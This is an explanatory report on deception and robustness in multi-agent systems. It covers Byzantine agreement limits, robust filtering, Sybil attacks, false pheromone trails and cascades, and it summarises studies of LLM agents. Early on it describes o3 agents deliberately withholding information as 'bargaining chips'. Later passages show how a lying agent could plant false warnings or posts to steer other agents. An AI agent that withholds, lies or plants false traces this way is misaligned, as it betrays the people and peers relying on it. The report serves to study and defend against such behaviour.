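| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 95 percent when the system answered for it, so it could clearly do the task, but it failed when its own agents had to answer. The agents' private notes suggest that much of this failure was deliberate. Yadav and colleagues found language about withholding or bargaining in 39 percent of the notes by o3 agents, and none in the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Another decided to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept its own copy after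 sending.

The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that wouldn't cooperate, but in the ordinary version it answered 95 percent of requests truthfully, and its notes almost never mention holding anything back. Its result fell from 50 to 17 percent when the system asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, which should have made the work easier. In that version, its agents also failed to submit about four in ten of the tasks for which they already had all the information, which withholding can't explain. The flood of requests may have confused them.

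The study by Yadav and colleagues is better evidence of withholding than of lying. It reports the share of requests that received a truthful answer, which was 60 percent for o3 and 45 percent for GPT-5-mini. The remaining requests include those that agents ignored, delayed or answered with an altered value, and the paper doesn't separate them.

Seeing a table of what each of the others had earned may have encouraged agents to withhold things they could have shared at no loss to themselves. When the researchers hid this table, along with public notices and the agents' own earlier notes, GPT-5-mini completed 49 percent more tasks and o3 completed 22 percent more. Sonnet 4 completed 15 percent fewer, perhaps because it had used that information to coordinate.

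A small bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information, had a much larger effect on o3. Its output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100. The o3 agents therefore don't seem to have been set on making the others fail. They may have treated information as something to trade and accepted the bonus in exchange.

The paper's data don't show a relationship between capability and cooperation, although its title suggests that more capable models cooperate less. Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample. The models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the newest ones behave.

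### Can receivers catch a liar?

A receiver can catch a false report if it has something to compare it with. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing between routes, about a world it couldn't see. Its only information came from four scripted scouts that reported on overlapping parts of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered for the decision. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable.

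Suppose two honest scouts report that traffic on the northern route moves at 60 kilometres per hour, and the liar reports 15. An agent that averages the three reports calculates a speed of 45 and wrongly takes a southern route where traffic moves at 50. A more careful agent notices that one scout contradicts the other two, and ignores that scout from then on.

A contradiction between only two sources is less useful. Yadav and colleagues print a sample of one agent's records, in which the agent received two values for the same sales figure, 71 from one peer and 66 from another. It noted that the 66 "seems degraded". At least one value had to be wrong, but the agent couldn't tell which from the two numbers alone.

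As the lying scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. In general, newer models came closer to the score of an agent that knows which source to ignore.

This liar was fairly easy to catch because it followed a script, so it didn't adapt when contradicted, and it lied about things other scouts could see. A cleverer liar would tell the truth where the scouts' reports overlap and lie only where they don't. On the cluster, this method could expose a lie about the load but not one about the urgency of G's job.

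### Can they recognise the one that is right?

A receiver that becomes wary of any agent that disagrees with the rest may ignore one that is right when the others are wrong. Anthropic tested for this with a method from psychology called a hidden profile. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and each fact showing that the other was better was known to only one agent. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 trials per model and counted how often a majority chose the better option.

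Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running on the other models. The task was easy with all the facts, since a single agent that had them chose correctly nearly every time.

For comparison, if four agents each tossed a coin to choose, a majority would pick the better option 31 percent of the time, counting ties as failures. So most of these groups gained little or nothing from discussion, and some did worse than chance because the shared facts led them to agree on the wrong answer.

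None of the agents in this test lied. A group can fail because the agent with the decisive fact never mentions it or gives in too early, or because the others hear the fact and give it too little weight. The success rate doesn't separate these causes, so it can't show how much of the failure is due to the receivers. Studies of people find the same pattern, with groups mostly discussing what everyone already knows.

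Huang and colleagues give an example in which the lone agent did speak up. Several agents gathered popular news reports about a supposed battery breakthrough, while one slower agent found that the scientists had withdrawn their paper because they couldn't reliably reproduce the data. Another agent then judged whether the claim was true. In some runs it accepted the withdrawal as decisive, but in others it sided with the majority and cited continued public interest, which isn't evidence that the battery works.

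### Why more suspicion doesn't solve both problems

In the scout test, the agent should ignore the source that disagrees with the others, but in the test with hidden facts, it should listen to that source. Anthropic therefore warns that making agents more sceptical in general would fix one problem but worsen the other.

Suppose an agent believes a lone dissenter 30 percent of the time, whatever the dissenter says. It will reject 70 percent of the liars but accept only 30 percent of the honest agents with unique information. If it believes dissenters 60 percent of the time, it will accept 60 percent of the honest ones but reject only 40 percent of the liars. The two success rates always add up to 100 percent. Telling an agent that some of its peers may lie mostly changes how often it believes dissenters, which fits the experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, where such warnings made agreement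 less likely.

Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so it can't simply have been more suspicious or more trusting than the other models. It must have distinguished the two situations to some extent. Anthropic doesn't explain how, but an agent could use one difference between the tests. The lying scout contradicted what others had observed about the same thing, while the agent with a hidden fact added something about which the others had no evidence. An agent could therefore reasonably check whether the majority has any evidence on the specific point in dispute, and ignore the majority's size if it has none.

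That question doesn't settle every case. Suppose F warns the other agents that maintenance will close the link at 15:00. They have all measured a working link, but their measurements can't show whether it will stay open, so six agents that haven't heard of any maintenance shouldn't outvote one that has. However, F could also send the same warning falsely, to keep the link free for itself at 15:00.

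The best response then depends on what each mistake would cost. If the warning is true and B ignores it, B's job will stop halfway and B will lose four hours. If the warning is false and B believes it, B will lose one hour by waiting. B should therefore act on the warning if the chance that it is true, *p*, satisfies

4 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/5

B should wait as long as more than one in five of F's warnings are true, even if most of them are false. Once F knows this, it can use false warnings to make B wait, as long as it stays above that threshold.

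People can deal with this without each listener needing better judgement. Anthropic points out that courts discount the testimony of witnesses who stand to gain but protect a lone witness, and that liars risk their reputations. Agents that meet for the first time have no reputations to check, but B can at least ask who benefits if it believes the warning. A warning from an agent that has already finished its work deserves more trust than the same warning from F, which wants the 15:00 slot.

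## How many false reporters can a group withstand?

Comparing reports protects a group only if enough of its members are honest. The number needed depends on whether a liar can tell different agents different things, which agents can talk to each other, and whether agents can prove who said what. Computer scientists worked out the basic limits around 1980 for machines whose processors might fail in any way.

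### Why three agents can't handle one liar

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) studies when a group can agree on what each member reported. All honest agents must end up with the same list of reports, and each honest agent's entry must match what that agent really reported. A liar's entry on that list can be anything. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retells the problem as a story about generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The term "Byzantine agent" comes from this story.

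Suppose the group consists of A, B and G. G tells A that it will run at 14:00 and tells B that it will run at 15:00. When A and B compare what G told them, B says 15:00. A can't tell whether G told them different things or G is honest and B is lying about what G said. If G is honest, A has to write down 14:00, because that is what G reported to it. Since A can't rule that case out, it has to write down 14:00 either way. B reasons the same way and writes down 15:00, so their lists differ.

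If A and B agree to cross out G's entry whenever they hear conflicting versions of it, a lying B can erase an honest G's report by claiming to have heard something else. More rounds of questions don't help either, because a lying G can keep telling each of them what an honest G would say if the other were the liar.

The same argument shows that six agents cannot withstand two liars. Suppose the six are divided into three pairs, with both liars in one pair. Each pair then plays the part of one agent in the story. In general, *m* liars can defeat any group of 3*m* agents or fewer, so a group needs at least 3*m* + 1. The seven agents on the cluster can handle two liars, but handling three would take ten agents.

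### How four agents can

With a third honest agent, two rounds of messages are enough to withstand one false reporter. In the first round, every agent reports its plan to the others. In the second, each passes on what it heard. Each agent then has three versions of every other agent's report, one direct and two second-hand, and records whichever version appears at least twice. If G tells A and B 14:00 but tells C 15:00, A and B both pass on 14:00, so all three record 14:00 as G's report.

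| | Heard from G | Heard from the other two | Writes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14:00 | 14:00 (B), 15:00 (C) | 14:00 |
| B | 14:00 | 14:00 (A), 15:00 (C) | 14:00 |
| C | 15:00 | 14:00 (A), 14:00 (B) | 14:00 |

If G names a different hour to each of them, they all see three different versions and leave G's entry blank. G can't spoil an honest agent's entry either. If G misquotes C to A, A still has the right version from both C and B.

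Each additional liar requires another round, so tolerating two liars among seven agents takes three rounds, with messages such as "C told me that B told it that G said 14:00". The procedure doesn't identify who lied or test whether a report is true.

Once the honest agents have the same list, they can all apply the same rule to it, such as taking the median, and get the same answer. The median stays between the lowest and highest honest reports as long as most agents are honest. If agents post their reports on a public board, where nobody can tell different agents different things, they all have the same list from the start. The group then needs only 2*m* + 1 members to withstand *m* false reporters, so seven agents could find a usable load figure even if three of them lied.

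### Networks with missing links

So far, every agent could talk directly to every other. When some links are missing, messages have to pass through other agents, and a liar in the middle can change them. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that withstanding *m* liars then also requires a connectivity of at least 2*m* + 1. A network's connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it.

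Suppose A can reach D only through B and C. A reports a load of 80 percent, B forwards 80 and C forwards 40. D can't tell whether B or C changed the figure. With a third go-between, two honest versions would outnumber the false one. A ring of agents can split when two of them drop out, so it can't reliably handle even one false reporter, however many agents it contains.

### What signatures change

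With three agents, A couldn't check B's account of what G had said. Digital signatures solve this by attaching a code to each message that only the sender can produce and anyone can check. An agent can still lie about its own plans or refuse to forward a message, but it can't alter someone else's message without exposing itself.

If G now signs "14:00" for A and "15:00" for B, A and B forward these messages to each other, which gives both of them proof that G contradicted itself. They leave G's entry blank. A lying B can no longer frame an honest G, because it can't forge G's signature on a "15:00" message.

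The number of rounds is still *m* + 1. With fewer rounds, G could give an accomplice a second signed message to show to just one agent at the last moment. The extra rounds ensure that any such message passes through at least one honest agent early enough for everyone to see it.

Pease and colleagues proved that, with signatures, the honest agents can agree on the list however many liars there are. In a later note on their paper, Lamport gives the requirement as 2*m* + 1 agents for *m* liars. The two results probably concern different problems, since a group that wants to take a median or a majority from its list still needs more honest agents than liars.

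### Dropping the extremes

These procedures demand a lot of each agent. It has to relay what others said over several rounds, and when links are missing it generally has to know the layout of the whole network. In many decentralised groups, an agent knows only its own neighbours. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied a rule for such groups called W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). It needs a limit *m* on the number of liars, which they write as *F*. In every round, each agent does the following:

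1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it drops the *m* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *m*. It does the same with the *m* lowest values below its own.
3. It averages what remains with its own value.

Suppose the six honest agents measure loads of 57, 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 percent, G always reports 0, and everyone hears everyone. The plain average of the seven figures is 51. If the honest agents keep averaging, each round multiplies their common figure by 6/7, so it falls to about 13 after ten rounds and eventually approaches 0.

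With *m* = 1, the agent at 60 drops 62 and 0. It averages 57, 58, 59 and 61 with its own 60 and gets 59. The agents at 57, 58, 59 and 61 also get 59, and the one at 62 gets 59.5. The group then settles at 59, and G's zeros have no effect.

The rule discards the most extreme values, so no agent had to work out that G was the liar. In the first round, however, it made five of the agents discard the honest reading of 62. G can still skew the result by telling a smaller lie. If it always reports 62, the group settles at just over 60 instead of 59.

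It can't do more than that, because no honest agent's figure can leave the range of the honest readings. A false value above every honest one could survive step 2 only if *m* other values were at least as high, and those would have to be false too, which would make *m* + 1 liars. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that this protection holds in any network, but whether the agents also reach agreement depends on how the links are arranged.

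### Which networks the filter works in

An agent that drops several values may drop everything it hears from one part of the group. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two teams of four. Each agent has links to its three teammates and to two agents on the other team. Suppose every agent reports honestly, one team reads 50, the other reads 70, and *m* = 2. Each agent hears exactly two values that differ from its own and drops both, so the teams stay at 50 and 70 forever.

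By the classical tests, this network could handle two false reporters, because it has more than seven agents and five would have to be removed to split it. Relayed messages would therefore succeed with two false reporters, but the filter fails even with none because each agent looks only at its neighbours.

The filter needs a property that LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate teams picked from it, at least one team has a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that team. If *r* is *m* + 1, that member keeps at least one outside value after filtering, and its team starts to move. In the example, no member of either team has more than two outside neighbours, so the network isn't 3-robust.

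The only members with enough neighbours outside their team may be liars, who can prevent the honest members of two teams from agreeing by never changing their own figures. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore define a stronger version of robustness, called (*r*, *s*)-robustness. It requires that, for any two teams, either every member of one team has at least *r* neighbours outside that team, or at least *s* members across both teams each have at least *r* neighbours outside their own.

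The requirement depends on what the liars can do and how one counts them.

| Liars | What the filter needs | Is the condition exact? |
|---|---|---|
| At most *m* in the group, each telling everyone the same thing | An (*m* + 1, *m* + 1)-robust network | Yes |
| At most *m* among any honest agent's neighbours, each telling everyone the same thing | A (2*m* + 1)-robust network | No, this is enough but not always necessary |
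| At most *m*, counted either way, who may tell different agents different things | The network of honest agents alone is (*m* + 1)-robust | Yes |

LeBlanc and colleagues proved the first condition and also found exact conditions for liars that equivocate. *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems*, a set of slides that cites their work, states the condition in the last row. That condition is hard to use in practice because nobody knows in advance which agents are honest. Designers can instead make the whole network (2*m* + 1)-robust. Removing up to *m* neighbours from each agent lowers robustness by at most *m*, so the remaining network is still (*m* + 1)-robust. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022), 2*m*-robustness isn't enough in general, because for every *m* some 2*m*-robust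 network fails.

If every agent hears every other, each member of the smaller of two teams hears from at least half the group outside its team, because that team contains at most half the agents. The conditions then give the classical minimum group sizes of 3*m* + 1 agents for *m* liars that can equivocate and 2*m* + 1 for *m* liars that can't. In a fully linked group of seven, the filter can therefore withstand two liars that can equivocate or three that can't.

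*Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) describes these requirements as strict and possibly hard to satisfy in practice. They are also hard to check. In *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) proved that deciding whether a network is *r*-robust is coNP-complete for any *r* of 2 or more, so no known method is fast for all large networks. They describe a network of two fully linked halves in which each agent has one partner in the other half. With 100 agents, 50 would have to be removed to split the network, but it is only 1-robust.

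Building a robust network is much easier than checking one. According to the slides, a network stays (*r*, *s*)-robust when a newcomer links to at least *r* + *s* − 1 existing members. Five fully linked agents form a 3-robust network, which stays 3-robust if each newcomer adds three links. A hundred agents then need 295 links, instead of the 4,950 needed to link every pair, and the filter can handle one liar among each honest agent's neighbours, even one that tells different neighbours different things.

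### Language models trying to agree

All these guarantees apply to agents that follow a fixed procedure. Berdoz and colleagues tested language models that negotiated in their own words. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round it proposed a number with a short justification, saw everyone's proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

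Without any liars, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in valid consensus. The agents ran on two small open models from Alibaba, and succeeded in 15.8 percent of runs with Qwen3-8B and 67.4 percent with Qwen3-14B. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen. Most failures were timeouts. A simple program would have succeeded every time, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest opening proposal, so the task is hard only for agents that have to find such a rule while talking.

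The instructions also mattered. The larger model reached valid consensus in 59.1 percent of runs when its instructions warned that malicious agents might be present, and in 75.4 percent when they said there were none and told the agents to trust each other. Berdoz and colleagues incorrectly describe the second version as leaving out any mention of malicious agents. The 16-point gap compares a warning with a reassurance, so it doesn't show how agents would do if their instructions didn't mention malicious agents.

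Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest agents running on the larger model. Even one liar sharply reduced the rate of valid consensus. Most failures happened because the honest agents ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid value.

This last result is weaker evidence of the honest agents' resistance than it seems. The liars were told to prevent agreement. They won if time ran out and lost if all the honest agents agreed on any number, so they had no reason to steer the group to a false one. Liars trying to get a particular number accepted might have corrupted the outcome more often.

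The rules of the game may also have contributed to the timeouts. With four liars among twelve agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop, so one hesitant agent could hold up the rest. One line in their instructions also required *all* agents to propose the same value to win, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first line would wait for the liars to propose the same value too.

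The experiment used one family of models, one type of attack and 25 runs for each setting that included liars, so it can't show how much better larger models would do. Its liars may also have been weaker than real ones, since they couldn't forge identities, block messages or send conflicting messages to different agents.

### Having several judges score the answers

Text answers can't be averaged, but agents can score them and combine the scores. DecentLLMs, the leaderless system in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, does this with two groups of agents. Workers answer a question independently. Evaluators then give every answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as logical consistency, and send their scores to each other. Each evaluator combines the scores with the same formula, and the answer with the highest result wins.

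The formula treats each evaluator's five scores as a point in space and takes the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points. A few extreme scores move it much less than they would move an average, and they can't move it arbitrarily far as long as more than half of the evaluators are honest.

In the paper's main example, eight honest evaluators scored the answers of nine honest workers and one lying worker. Lying evaluators gave the lying worker 100 points and everyone else 0. The system still chose a correct answer with six lying evaluators, but with seven it chose the lying worker's answer.

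In the scores printed in the paper, the honest evaluators gave the best answer a total of 710 points and the liar's answer 181. Each lying evaluator adds 100 points to the liar's total, so a plain average would also have chosen the right answer with up to five liars. The geometric median helped the group withstand one more. With seven liars, the ordinary median of the total scores would still have ranked a correct answer first. The lowest honest score for the best answer was 66, and the highest for the liar's was 39.

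Plain averaging did so well because the lie was easy to see. The lying worker's answers contained advertisements and randomly changed numbers, so honest evaluators gave them very low scores. The evaluators were less reliable at scoring honest mistakes. One wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, while a correct one received 55.6. A liar that wrote a plausible wrong answer would start with a score much closer to the top and need fewer accomplices.

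On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods in which the group votes on a leader's proposal. The two lower scores are estimates, not results from running those methods. They are based on the assumption that the leader always proposes the worst answer that could still pass the vote. A typical leader would sometimes propose a better one.

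### Having each agent judge for itself

DecentLLMs needs a separate panel of judges whose members all hear each other. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted the filter of LeBlanc and colleagues so that each agent needs only its neighbours. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, every agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. In each round it then does the following:

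1. It exchanges answers with its neighbours and scores theirs itself.
2. Of the answers that score lower than its own, it drops up to *m* with the lowest scores.
3. It rewrites its answer after reading the rest, along with the scores it gave them.

With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 calls to a language model. Lee and colleagues compared it with CP-WBFT, an earlier method in which agents report their own confidence and the others favour the most confident answers. The liars in their tests gave a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence. Each test had four strong agents, joined by two weak ones and one liar in the first two tests and by three liars in the third. The figures are the strong agents' accuracy on mathematics problems when every agent could talk to every other.

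| Test | Strong agents' model | Before talking | After Self-Anchored Consensus | After CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 72% | 47% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 67% | 0% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 93% | 10% |

The comparison shows clearly that an agent shouldn't trust a sender's own claim about its reliability. It is weaker evidence for the new protocol, because the attack targets a number that CP-WBFT uses and Self-Anchored Consensus doesn't. Lee and colleagues didn't test liars who write wrong solutions designed to earn a high score from the receiver.

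On the two harder tests, the strong agents would also have done better without any discussion. The weak agents did gain from it, with their accuracy on MATH-500 rising from 42 to 55 percent. The published results don't include a simple vote on the opening answers, which would show whether six rounds of discussion are worthwhile. In a smaller test with 30 common-sense questions, the strong agents started and ended at 83 percent but were at 70 percent one round before the end, so the result can depend on when the agents stop.

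Lee and colleagues recommend a network that is at least (*m* + 1)-robust, a weaker requirement than the (2*m* + 1)-robustness that guarantees agreement on numbers. Their guarantees are also weaker. After filtering, information can still spread from at least one agent to all the others, and every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent. The second guarantee holds only for agents that are reliable themselves. If a weak agent scores its own answer 0.1, a liar's 0.2 and a good one 0.9, it drops nothing, because no answer scored below its own. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent has the opposite problem, because it gives correct answers low scores and drops them.

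Self-Anchored Consensus kept most of the strong agents' accuracy with three liars among seven agents, while the classical limit allows only two. This doesn't contradict the limit, which applies to agents that have no information except each other's messages. An agent can check a mathematical solution by working through it, but it can't check G's claim that its job is urgent, so scoring wouldn't help the cluster.

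### When the count itself is wrong

All the limits so far depend on the number of agents, and Pease and colleagues assume that a receiver can always tell who sent a message. On an open network, one party may run many agents under different names, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Suppose G registers a second name on the cluster and reports 0 under both. With *m* = 1, the agent at 60 drops only one of the zeros and gets 49 instead of 59, and the figures keep falling in later rounds. With three names, G would exceed the limit of any method that relies on unsigned private messages, because a group with three false agents needs at least ten members and this one would have nine. Signatures don't prevent this, because each false name can have a valid signature of its own.

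In 2002 John Douceur argued that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one liar can always pose as many agents except under unrealistic assumptions. The group can make names expensive, for example by requiring a deposit for each, but a liar can still use as many as it can afford. On the cluster, an administrator could issue one identity to each research team. This would restore a little central control, though the administrator wouldn't need to see the agents' messages or direct their work.

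The count can also be wrong when no agent lies, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five of the seven agents run on one model and misread the log as 40 percent, while the other two correctly read 80. Even with *m* = 2, each of the five drops both correct readings and stays at 40, and the other two gradually move there too. Counting how many of the seven agents might fail is therefore a poor way to set *m* if one flaw can affect five of them at once.

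A filter can also discard a true reading when only one agent has it. If F alone measures a congested stretch of the link and reports 95 percent, the others will drop its reading in every round, as they would a false one. Setting *m* higher protects against more liars but also discards more honest readings like F's. Filters therefore suit quantities that all agents can measure, where an honest agent has little reason to be far from the rest. In the hidden-facts test, each agent knew something the others didn't, so the same rule would have discarded the facts the group needed.

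## What happens when the shared record is false?

A false trace in a shared environment is harder to deal with than a false message. A filter compares figures that arrive in the same round from neighbours an agent knows, and traces don't arrive that way. Suppose the seven agents avoid hours that earlier agents have marked as jammed. G wants 14:00 for itself, so it adds false marks to that hour. It needs to do this only once, because agents that arrive later will still read the marks. If the marks don't show who left them, nobody can blame G for them.

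Honest agents can also help a false trace persist. If a trace falsely marks a link as taken at 14:00, the other agents stay away and never find out that it is free. Ant trails attract rather than repel, so ants that follow a false trail may add their own scent to it.

### False trails in a computer network

Zhong and Evans describe an early case in *When Ants Attack*. It involves AntNet, a scheme for routing data through a network, modelled on foraging ants. Small packets explore routes to a destination and return with the trip time. Each node on the way back accepts the reported time without checking it and raises its score for the link that led to a fast trip. Data then follows the link with the best score.

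In the simulated network, data could travel from node 0 to node 4 through node 1, which took 3.2 milliseconds, or through nodes 2 and 3, which took 4.8. Zhong and Evans made node 2 report that the trip from there to node 4 took no time. Node 0 added 1.6 milliseconds for its own link to node 2, so the slower route looked twice as fast as the faster one. All the data gradually moved to the slower route, which passed through a node that the attacker controlled.

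The damage stays local because each honest node adds the delay it measured itself. If node 3 had sent the false report instead, its route would only have tied with the good one and received about half the data. A false report from a node further from node 0 couldn't have made that node's route look better than the good one.

A compromised node can also forge packets that never made a trip. Numbering the packets prevents this, because nodes can then reject any returning packet that didn't pass through them on the way out. Signatures can prevent most false trip times, because each node can then falsify only the time for its own link. But Zhong and Evans consider signatures at every step too demanding for many systems of this kind.

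### A few ants can starve a colony

*Hacking the Colony* (Aswale, López and colleagues, 2022) simulated a colony of 1,024 ants looking for food. Some of them, called detractors, laid food trails that led nowhere, and the other ants couldn't tell these from genuine ones. The researchers varied the number of detractors and how fast their trails faded, and ran each setting 20 times.

| Detractors | How fast false trails fade | Food collected per honest ant |
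|---|---|---|
| None | | 21.74 |
| 4 (0.39%) | Never | about 1.1 |
| 32 (3.13%) | As fast as genuine ones | 0.14 |
| 128 (12.5%) | Five times as fast | 0.12 |
| 512 (50%) | Never | 0.02 |

A few detractors were enough to keep honest ants circling the nest, because the detractors kept returning and surrounding it with fresh false scent. With 32 detractors, 13 percent of the honest ants found food, nearly all in the first fifth of the simulation. Most of those ants got stuck when they returned to the nest.

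The honest ants in this model did not strengthen the false trails, because they laid food scent only after finding food. If every passing ant had left scent, as in the experiments with Argentine ants, the ants following a false trail would have strengthened it. On the other hand, Aswale and colleagues started the detractors facing the food source, so the results apply to a well-aimed attack.

They also tested a defence that uses a second scent, a "cautionary pheromone", as a warning. An honest ant lays more and more of it as it follows food trails without finding food. Ants ignore a trail where the warning is stronger than the food scent. With 32 detractors, the best settings raised the harvest from 0.14 to more than 8 pieces per ant, still less than half of what the colony collected when nobody attacked it. Ants that lost patience too quickly also ignored genuine trails. The defence failed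 against 512 detractors whose trails never faded, because the warnings wore off.

Only honest ants laid warnings in the simulation. If detractors could lay them too, they might hide the food by covering the genuine trail with warnings.

In *Robust Mitigation Strategy for Misleading Pheromone Trails in Foraging Robot Swarms*, Luna and Lu (2025) replaced anonymous trails with trails that recorded who laid them and the expected travel time. In their simulation, 24 robots collected resources while detractors laid trails to places where the robots were lost for good. If a robot didn't return from a trail in time, the trail's creator received a strike, and so did robots that had laid trails close by. A robot with five strikes was excluded from the swarm until a missing robot came back late and cleared it.

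Without an attack, the swarm collected about 85 percent of the resources. This fell to 58 percent with 10 percent detractors and to 44 percent with 50 percent detractors. Luna and Lu report that the defence improved these results by 16 and 12 percent respectively. They don't say whether they mean percentage points, but the swarm stayed well below 85 percent either way. Robot losses fell almost to zero after 16 minutes, though this may partly be because few robots were left. The swarm also has to lose several robots before the defence can identify a detractor, and the defence can penalise an honest robot for laying a trail near a false one.

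### Letting old marks fade

A simpler protection is to let all traces fade. Under the trail formula with 10 percent evaporation per step, a false deposit of strength 10 falls below 1 after 22 steps. But a true deposit fades just as fast. If each step is an hour, a correct warning about a fault that lasts all week is nearly gone within a day.

Aswale and colleagues found that it took more detractors to do the same damage when false trails evaporated faster. This doesn't show that fast evaporation helps in general, because they sped it up only for the false trails, and a designer who could do that would already know which trails were false.

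Fading also removes only the marks that nobody renews. If agents that follow the false mark add 1 to it at every step, its strength stays at 10. A better rule would let an agent renew a mark only after checking it. On the cluster, an agent would have to test the link at 14:00 before marking that hour again.

### Why two posts can be enough

Agents can also mislead each other by recording what they chose to do. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this happens even when every agent is honest and reasons correctly.

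Suppose the cluster gets a backup link that is equally likely to be fast or slow. The agents decide one after another whether to use it. Each runs a quick test that is right 70 percent of the time, then posts its decision but not its test result.

A goes first and follows its test. If A posts "use" and B's test is also good, B posts "use" as well. If B's test is bad, the two tests cancel out and B tosses a coin. C now sees two "use" posts, but its own test is bad. If the link is fast, the probability of two "use" posts is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. If it is slow, the probability is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. Taking its own bad test into account, C calculates

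chance that the link is fast = (0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) ≈ 0.57

C should therefore use the link despite its own test. Since C would have posted "use" whatever its test showed, D learns nothing from C's post and faces the same choice C did. So D and all later agents use the link too. This is a cascade, a run of agents that copy earlier choices and ignore their own observations.

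By the paper's formula, the group ends up in the wrong cascade about 25 percent of the time, which is only slightly better than a single test, which is wrong 30 percent of the time. If seven agents ran independent tests and took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 13 percent of the time.

A liar can exploit this. If the backup link is slow and G posts "use" twice under different names before anyone else posts, every honest agent that reasons like C will use the link. Even one false post at the start raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 25 to 74 percent.

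Cascades are also easy to break, because they depend on a couple of early posts no matter how many agents have joined since. If C thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance that someone planted both posts, it should follow its own test, and the others can then learn from its post again. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that public evidence slightly weaker than one agent's test can also break a cascade. In their example with 1,000 agents and tests that are right 75 percent of the time, publishing about ten extra test results raises the chance of ending in the right cascade from 81 to 98 percent.

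Agents can avoid the problem by posting what they observed. If C posts its bad test result, later agents can count it even if C decides to use the link. Two planted results would still mislead C, but after 20 honest tests the record would indicate the correct choice 89 percent of the time, and this figure rises with more tests. A liar that can post without limit could still add enough false results to outnumber the honest ones.

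Agents that use DeLM's shared log already post evidence in this way, and Mao and colleagues also have them state when each entry applies. A reported failure stays open until someone addresses it, and agents must resolve any relevant failures before submitting their work. These reports work somewhat like the ants' warning scent, except that other agents can check the reasons for the warning.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

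The theory assumes that agents weigh evidence correctly, which language models may not do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a version of an experiment that sociologists ran on people in 2006. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, read the lyrics of four and decided which of those to recommend. Some agents, in groups of 720, also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. For each model, the researchers compared these groups with agents that decided alone.

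When the list put the most popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to agents that decided alone did, for all 13 models. Separate groups of the same model also ended up with different favourites. In 15 of the 16 groups in the human experiment, later choices moved back towards the songs that people liked independently, but groups of language models showed no consistent move of this kind.

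The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to the songs and downloaded them, while the models only read lyrics. Nobody lied in either experiment, and neither had a correct answer. But the comparison shows that a few early entries, even sincere ones, can steer hundreds of later agents.

More capable models followed the crowd less. With the sorted list, the correlation between a model's general capability and how far its groups' choices departed from independent ones was −0.85. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, claims the opposite. It reports that large models agreed with each other more than 99.9 percent of the time and almost never corrected an error. They could have been copying each other, but agents that run on the same model often give the same answer without seeing each other's choices. The song experiment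 is more convincing on this point because it measured what the agents chose alone.

*Steering the Herd* (2025) found that language models overreact to evidence that contradicts what they already believe. The models therefore needed more agreement among others than the theory predicts before they ignored their own evidence. So two planted posts may not be enough to mislead every model.

### When agents repeat what they believe

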